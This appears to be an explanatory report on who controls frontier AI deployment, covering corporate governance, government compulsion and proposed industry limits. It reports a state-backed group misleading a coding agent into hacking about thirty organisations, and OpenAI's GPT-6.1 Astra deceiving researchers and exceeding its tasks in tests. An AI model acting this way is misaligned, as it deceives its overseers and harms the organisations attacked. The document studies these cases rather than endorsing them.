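# Who controls the deployment of powerful AI, and what reform would require

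## What separates cooperative deployment from state or military control?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A small number of companies build them, most of them American. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Deployment means putting such a model to use, whether by offering it to the public, giving it to a few chosen customers or running it inside a government. Until recently, the company that built a model made nearly all of these decisions itself. During 2025 and 2026, governments, armed forces, cloud providers and courts began to make or reverse some of them. The resulting arrangements range from shared oversight to something close to military command.

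### What a model is, and why one model has so many uses

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between nodes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers produce the weights by passing huge amounts of text, images and other data through layers of these nodes while an algorithm adjusts each connection until the output improves. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The chips and data centres used to train and run models are called compute. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies try.

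Most customers use a model remotely, sending requests over a network to the provider's computers without access to the model's weights. The provider can log requests, refuse them or close the account. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model) gives up these controls, but users still need hardware to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. An intelligence agency could afford that, but a small clinic could not.

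California and the federal government define frontier AI models differently. California's 2025 statute, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, printed in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count, using a classified test of their skill at cyber operations. The federal order could therefore cover a model that is good at breaking into computers but was trained with too little computation to meet California's threshold.

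Cooperative deployment is hard to separate from state or military control mainly because advanced AI models are general-purpose. In their findings, California's legislators listed medicine and wildfire forecasting among the expected benefits of these models, and hacking and biological attack among the dangers. In software, finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to exploit it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators took a commercial coding agent, a product that programmers rent to write and repair software, and told it that the job was defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded,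 and the operators had to check the agent's output by hand because it invented some results, but they did not need a specialised weapon.

US forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (*The AI Balance of Power*). No inspector could classify a model as medical or military by examining its weights. So the argument is mostly about people and their purposes, and much less about the model itself.

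### Five powers inside the word "control"

Control of a model includes at least five powers. Ownership is legal title to the company and its model, together with the revenue. Custody of the weights means having a copy on machines that one can switch on and off. Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. The choice of users is the power to decide, after launch, who may keep using the model and who is cut off. The choice of uses is the power to decide what those users may do with the model, which developers usually exercise through contract conditions called usage terms.

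Release authority overlaps with the choice of users, since a release is always to someone. But these divisions roughly match those other writers use. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" obscures more than it explains, and focuses instead on custody, release authority, access controls and decision rights. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise separates owning frontier AI from controlling it. Its title has become a common name for growing government direction of private AI companies without a transfer of ownership. However, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies "soft" to government equity stakes, which do transfer some ownership.

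Control over deployment depends less on ownership than one might expect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) offers genetically modified crops as a precedent. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system and who had to demonstrate their safety, without buying any biotechnology firms. Public stakes in AI companies were under discussion in Washington in June 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. But a minority stake on its own brings dividends and some votes, without a say over particular customers.

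Custody of the model's weights matters much more. The research institute RAND warns that an attacker who obtains a model's weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A lawful holder gets much the same freedom. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A government agency can run and modify it without any relationship with OpenAI, on computers with no outside connection, so no vendor can enforce usage terms or withdraw the service.

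There are two limits on this. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so holding a frontier model generally requires the developer's consent or government compulsion. Weights also cannot be run without compute, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power is in two countries.

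A company can keep its ownership while losing the other powers. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in private hands throughout the first half of 2026. In that time the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept any lawful military use of Claude (the choice of uses), and a June export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models (the choice of users). OpenAI ceded part of its release authority when, as Fried describes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the Trump administration's request. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also put pressure on custody. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company bound by that rule may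 still have the weights on its own servers, but it has lost most of the control that custody would otherwise give it.

These were separate events, and some were brief. The government lifted the export order within weeks, and OpenAI was responding to a request. If one model were permanently subject to all of them, however, the shareholders would keep the revenue but make no decisions about the model.

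A party can also hold a power without being able to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. The paper offers an argument rather than a measurement, but its definition is useful for checking whether formal rights can be exercised. A developer whose contract forbids some use, but who cannot see into the classified network where that use would happen, holds the choice of uses in name only.

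### Placing real arrangements on the scheme

State control exists when a government decides who may use a model and for what, even if a private company owns the model and keeps the weights in its own data centre. Military control is state control by defence or intelligence bodies. In cooperative deployment, developers, governments and affected states agree on the terms and share access and oversight, and no party can set the terms alone. A quick test is whether any one party could change the list of users without the others' consent.

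The commonest arrangement of all is none of these. It is plain private control, in which the developer decides alone.

Three invented cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a company sells remote access to anybody with a payment card; a clinic uses the model to draft letters and a programmer uses it to fix code. In the second, a company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so it supplies the model to forty banks, hospitals and power grids instead of releasing it generally. A committee made up of the company, its home government and the three foreign countries where some partners operate approves each partner and each permitted task, and no member can act alone. In the third, a defence ministry licenses a copy of a model and runs it on isolated computers, for cleared staff, on tasks that the ministry approves.

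| Power | Public release | Release to vetted partners | Classified government system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company | Company | Company |
| Custody of the weights | Company | Company | Ministry, for its copy |
| Release authority | Company | Committee | Ministry, for its copy |
| Choice of users | Company (accepts nearly everyone) | Committee | Ministry |
| Choice of uses | Company, through usage terms | Committee | Ministry |
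| Arrangement | Private control | Cooperative deployment | Military control |

Ownership is the same in every column of the table, but small changes in the lower rows move a case into another column, sometimes without any user noticing. If the company dissolves the committee and picks the forty partners itself, the same banks and hospitals keep their access, but the arrangement becomes private control. It then resembles what Anthropic did in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos model to a selected group of firms. If the home government picks the partners instead, the result is state control.

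Executive Order 14409 falls somewhere in between. It sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. Affected foreign states have no say in the decision. Control over the public release can also shift. If the company posts the model's weights online, everyone who downloads them gains custody and can decide in practice who uses the model and for what, and nobody can recall the copies.

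### Which institutions hold the powers

Developers start with all five powers, which is unusual for a technology this strategically important. Kim contrasts the internet, whose protocols came from federal agencies and publicly funded universities, with AI, where industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. Investors fund and own the developers, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that they could price in risk but more often reward speed. Cloud providers rent out the compute, so they can see problems early and cut off access. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a weakness in an Anthropic model shortly before the June restrictions, and The Cairo Review suggests that such firms may become "quasi-regulators".

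The White House directs federal agencies through executive orders and memoranda, within the limits of existing law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to a foreign place or person. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, sometimes before developers release them.

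The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, is a very large customer and can shut a supplier out of defence work. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, reportedly uses frontier models as well as deciding which ones the June order covers.

Legislatures can make voluntary practices mandatory. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers there must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Whether Congress should require testing before release was still an open question in July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service set out the options in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Courts can temporarily block a government decision or let it stand, and different federal courts did each in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

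China's government steers its AI companies through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of compute, mostly without owning them. The European Union regulates models on its own market but depends heavily on American ones, so it can lose access to them and have no power to restore it. International bodies mainly advise. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a warning about loss of control in September 2026, but it cannot halt a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different actors hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects them. Cooperative deployment would need such a structure, as well as a way to verify that each party to an agreement is keeping it.

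### Where the categories overlap

None of these labels determines how widely people can use a model. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories and have national supercomputing centres that give the public access to models, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security. The essay argues for public ownership, but its examples show that a democratic state can control deployment and still give the public access. Segal warns that private companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

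Publishing weights does not give a clear answer either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, open-weight models spread power but have a greater potential for misuse, while keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

An arrangement that is cooperative among its members can look like state control to outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and private developers would share the work and the results. The partnership would eventually conduct most of the largest training runs. The paper concedes that the number of frontier projects might fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. A government outside the alliance would then have only one project to approach.

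## How much can AI companies, investors and cloud providers decide for themselves?

Under private control, the developer alone decides who gets a model and when, but power within the company is divided. Safety staff test the model, executives decide whether to release it, and directors can replace the executives. Investors and cloud providers have leverage from outside. Several of these people could stop a release, though there is little public evidence that anyone has done so against a chief executive's wishes.

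### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The buyers got a claim on future profits but almost no say in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share, which divide the votes as follows.

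| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
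| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect their own successors and choose four of the company's seven directors. The founders' share of the vote normally decides the other three seats. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their share follows the public vote. They lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the holding company.

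The trust does not fully control one of its four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this "designated" director and put the matter to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust fills its other three seats freely and the founders fill three, so the designated director can hold the deciding vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the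 trust.

Anthropic's trust seems to have only indirect influence over whether the company releases a dangerous model. The trustees choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives release models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on releasing such a model. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions, which seems too strong.

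Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors can therefore turn down profitable releases, but this legal form gives the public no way to make them do so. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the trust.

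The trust's only visible acts so far have been appointments. In April 2026, for example, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, where he is one of two directors on the safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The current four have backgrounds in global health, national security policy, central banking and physics.

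Shareholders may also be able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend it. The required majority was to rise over time, but outsiders cannot easily check its current level because the trust agreement is not public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted shortly before the listing.

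### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI agreed to this in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. The memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, this is a much clearer veto than anything Frazier found at Anthropic.

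However, the people who hold the veto may not be very independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that there "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

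The arrangement could also change. If the structure got in the way of a stock market listing, one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

OpenAI's board has dismissed a chief executive once, when it removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could veto a decision on safety grounds. But the directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him and still lost, because the company could not run without its staff and funders.

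### How a test result becomes a release decision

Large developers publish safety frameworks, documents that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

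Tests show roughly which level a model has reached. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can intervene after that. A framework like this specifies what staff must measure and who must sign, but what counts as adequate is still a judgement, and the person who makes it is also responsible for the company's revenue.

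In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

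This is good evidence that a company can give up a nearly finished product for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about the formal veto. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, gave the public explanation, which suggests that management agreed with the decision and nobody had to overrule Altman. The commercial cost was probably modest, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

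In April 2026, Anthropic took a less drastic option by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. When a model is good at finding software flaws, a restricted release can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. But the developer decides who counts as a defender. A hospital or foreign power company left off the list has the same software flaws and no right of appeal. Anthropic's choice of users was not secure either, since the June export order overrode it for the company's most capable models.

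*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a company misses a revenue target. Neither case tested this.

### Money and computers

Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, published by Fortune in November, reports that a later filing showed about $895 billion in future spending of all kinds, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would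 take about thirteen years of revenue to cover the $895 billion.

The payments do not mean that Anthropic is about to run out of money, because they are spread over years and revenue has been growing quickly. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand even before the share sale. Anthropic could afford to delay one model by a few months. A long pause would be much harder, even if no investor objected, because the rent is due whether or not there is a new model to sell.

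Investors can also influence developers more directly. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and some of it arrives only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. A milestone tied to sales or a launch would reward an early release. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot elect directors. But as suppliers of compute, they can decide how much capacity to offer Anthropic, at what price, and whether to sell its models to their own cloud customers. Google also builds rival models, so it has a reason to hold Anthropic back as well as a stake in its success.

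A cloud provider can also go to the authorities, as Amazon reportedly did shortly before the June export order. That may be the quickest way for a provider to affect a release, since a government can stop it while the provider keeps its contract in place. These powers were designed for commerce, however, so a provider can use them in a billing dispute as well as in response to a real danger.

### Staff pressure

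Employees are harder to replace than most investors, and in November 2023 they helped reverse a board's decision in four days. In autumn 2026 some employees tried to push for caution. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* described a surge of public attention afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

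On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for more departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Christiano had chosen to join OpenAI's board a month earlier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion.

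Whether working inside a company does more good than leaving depends on whether insiders can change decisions. One more expert on Christiano's committee could matter a great deal if the committee is willing to use its veto, but otherwise his presence mostly makes OpenAI look better supervised than it is. Leaving also has a drawback, because the people most worried about safety go first and the tests fall to colleagues who worry less.

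So far the resignations have produced publicity and promises. Anthropic's listing went ahead ten weeks after Coxon left. The 2023 revolt worked because a large part of the workforce acted together over a few days, and employees have not acted on that scale in favour of slowing down.

### Could the labs agree to limits?

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to a rival. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but wants any slowdown in frontier AI development to apply across the industry.

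On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an arrangement. Under their proposal, reported by The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

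Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If that probability were one half, its perplexity would be 2, and if it predicted perfectly, 1. More capable base models generally have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that no lab may go below without better safeguards.

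Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a floor based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a lab could stay above the floor and still build a far more dangerous system. A lab could also train a model to predict the test passages badly, which would raise its score without affecting its other skills.

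Even with a better measure, an agreement among the labs would need someone to enforce it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Every signatory would have a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could detect some violations, but someone would still have to punish them. Cloud providers could refuse compute to an offender, but Google would be policing its own competitors and doesn't need an outside host itself. The labs could write penalties into a contract and sue each other, provided the contract was lawful.

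An agreement between AI companies not to sell a better product until certain conditions are met could well be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Section 1 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, and struck the ban down.

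Labs face less antitrust risk when they share test methods or publish common safety standards that each remains free to exceed or ignore. That would help with measurement but would not set a binding limit. For a binding limit, they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Firm legal protection for a binding limit would have to come from legislation.

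## What can the US government force an AI company to do?

No American statute gives the government a general power to direct AI companies. To compel a developer, officials have to rely on older laws, which Congress wrote for steel mills, foreign sanctions and patents. Those laws let the government have its orders filled first, demand information and block many foreign dealings. They give it much less power to change how a model behaves, and very little to take over a company without a new act of Congress.

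The main tools, apart from export controls, are these:

| Tool | What it permits | Who triggers it | Main limit | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priorities | Putting a government order ahead of other customers' orders | The president or a delegated agency | Mostly reaches products a company already sells | Regular use for software and IT services |
| Defense Production Act: compelled contracts and allocation | Making a company accept an order; dividing supplies among users | The president or a delegated agency | Courts have barely tested it | A threat in February 2026, but no order |
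| Defense Production Act: information | Requiring companies to report | The president or a delegated agency | Cannot stop a release | Reporting duty under a 2023 order, since revoked |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking or regulating dealings that involve foreign interests | The president, after declaring an emergency | Needs a foreign link | Limits on investment in Chinese AI |
| Patent secrecy order | Stopping an inventor from disclosing an invention | The patent office, usually at a defence agency's request | Needs a patent application | None publicly known |
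| Classification | Restricting access to government information | The president and designated officials | Does not cover purely private work | Military use of commercial models on classified networks |
| Seizure | Taking over a company's property | The president, if a statute allows it | Needs legal authority and compensation | None |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, the first year of the Korean War, gives the president broad authority over domestic industry in the name of national defence. Presidents delegate much of that authority to departments.

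The Defense Production Act is most often used to place priority orders. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity and the Pentagon placed a priority order for Claude, Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon before a bank that had signed up earlier, but both would get the same product. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes this power as well established.

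The same section of the Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract. He can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. An allocation order for AI might reserve part of a data centre for an intelligence agency, leaving less for commercial customers. But presidents have used this power so rarely since the 1950s that its exact limits are unclear. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, so the threat of prison for its executives is presumably the stronger deterrent.

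According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. An AI company could argue that a service is not scarce if several rivals also sell it. The government could reply that the statute requires these findings only for control of the general civilian market, so an order for a single defence contract does not need them.

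The Act's information power is the only one of the three that a president has so far aimed specifically at frontier models. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the companies would begin sharing safety test results with the government. Officials could learn from a report that a model was dangerous, but the reporting duty gave them no power to delay its release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein thinks the order still matters as a precedent because it makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

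The government can also use the Act to help AI companies in disputes with other parties. Baker (2025), in *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, wanted Trump to invoke it to resolve the copyright suits against developers.

The Defense Production Act might also help the labs agree on limits. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to support national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An agreement to slow down would be an odd use of a law meant to increase production, but if the president approved it, the labs would have more protection than a business review letter offers.

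Most of the Act is temporary. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The stopgap spending act that became law in September runs to the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. So in early December most of these powers appeared to be within a week of lapsing. The section on voluntary agreements is one of a few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

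When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though work under existing ones continues, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the last 40 years. One lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and the other from October to November 2025. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so a lapse would probably be short.

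Congress may also narrow the Act. In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it until 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency alone, which weakens this limit. An amendment posted on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) would also cap government control of civilian distribution at one year, with a possible 180-day extension. As of August, the bill had no Senate companion.

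### The threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

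The two threats are hard to reconcile. Rozenshtein points out that one treats Anthropic as a danger to military systems, while the other treats it as essential to the armed forces. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the Act as a tool to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

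By Friday the administration had apparently dropped this threat and chosen the supply-chain designation instead, as the legal website Lawfare reported. It never issued an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on whether one would have been lawful.

### Could the Act remove usage terms or compel retraining?

The answer depends on whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not already sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it can. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who argues that Congress should have said so clearly and did not. A federal regulation partly supports Baker, because it normally lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine does too, because it makes judges sceptical when the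 executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording.

If the narrower reading is right, the next question is whether Claude without its usage terms is a new product. The government would say no, because the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract differs. It could also cite the allocation power's broad language about conditions. Anthropic would answer that it sells a restricted service and that no customer can buy an unrestricted version. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

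However, dropping the terms might not give the Pentagon what it wanted, because developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and a model will still refuse them even if the contract allows them. The Pentagon might then have to demand that Anthropic retrain Claude.

The government would have a weaker case for forcing a company to retrain a model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts might not accept that this lets it make a company redesign a commercial model. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, finding that the government wanted power Congress had chosen not to confer. That case arose under the All Writs Act, a much vaguer statute, so the government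 would have a stronger starting position under the Defense Production Act.

Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech objection. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance could be compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some curation by algorithm is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could answer that it is buying a tool for its own use and that Anthropic remains free to say what it likes. No court has settled whether training a model counts as speech.

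A court might well uphold an order to drop usage terms, but an order to retrain would probably fail unless Congress changed the law. An order to hand over the weights would face much the same problem if the developer sells only remote access.

A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which can happen within days. But the threat can work without an order. A chief executive who faces possible prosecution, an uncertain lawsuit and the loss of a large customer may settle even when the company's lawyers think they would probably win. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, write that the attempt was likely the most expansive act of government AI regulation in American history. That seems overstated for a threat that lasted four days, but it did show the other labs what might happen to them if they refused.

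### Emergency powers and secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. A president could probably use it to stop an American lab from dealing with a named foreign customer or investor. It would be a poor way to make the lab serve the Pentagon, because a transaction between the two would be purely domestic.

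Courts have also limited this law. It exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. A lab could argue that a model's written answers qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs Trump had imposed under the same law.

Secrecy powers are narrower still. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. An order could cover a new chip design or training method, but only if somebody applies for a patent. AI labs can avoid these orders by keeping their methods as trade secrets.

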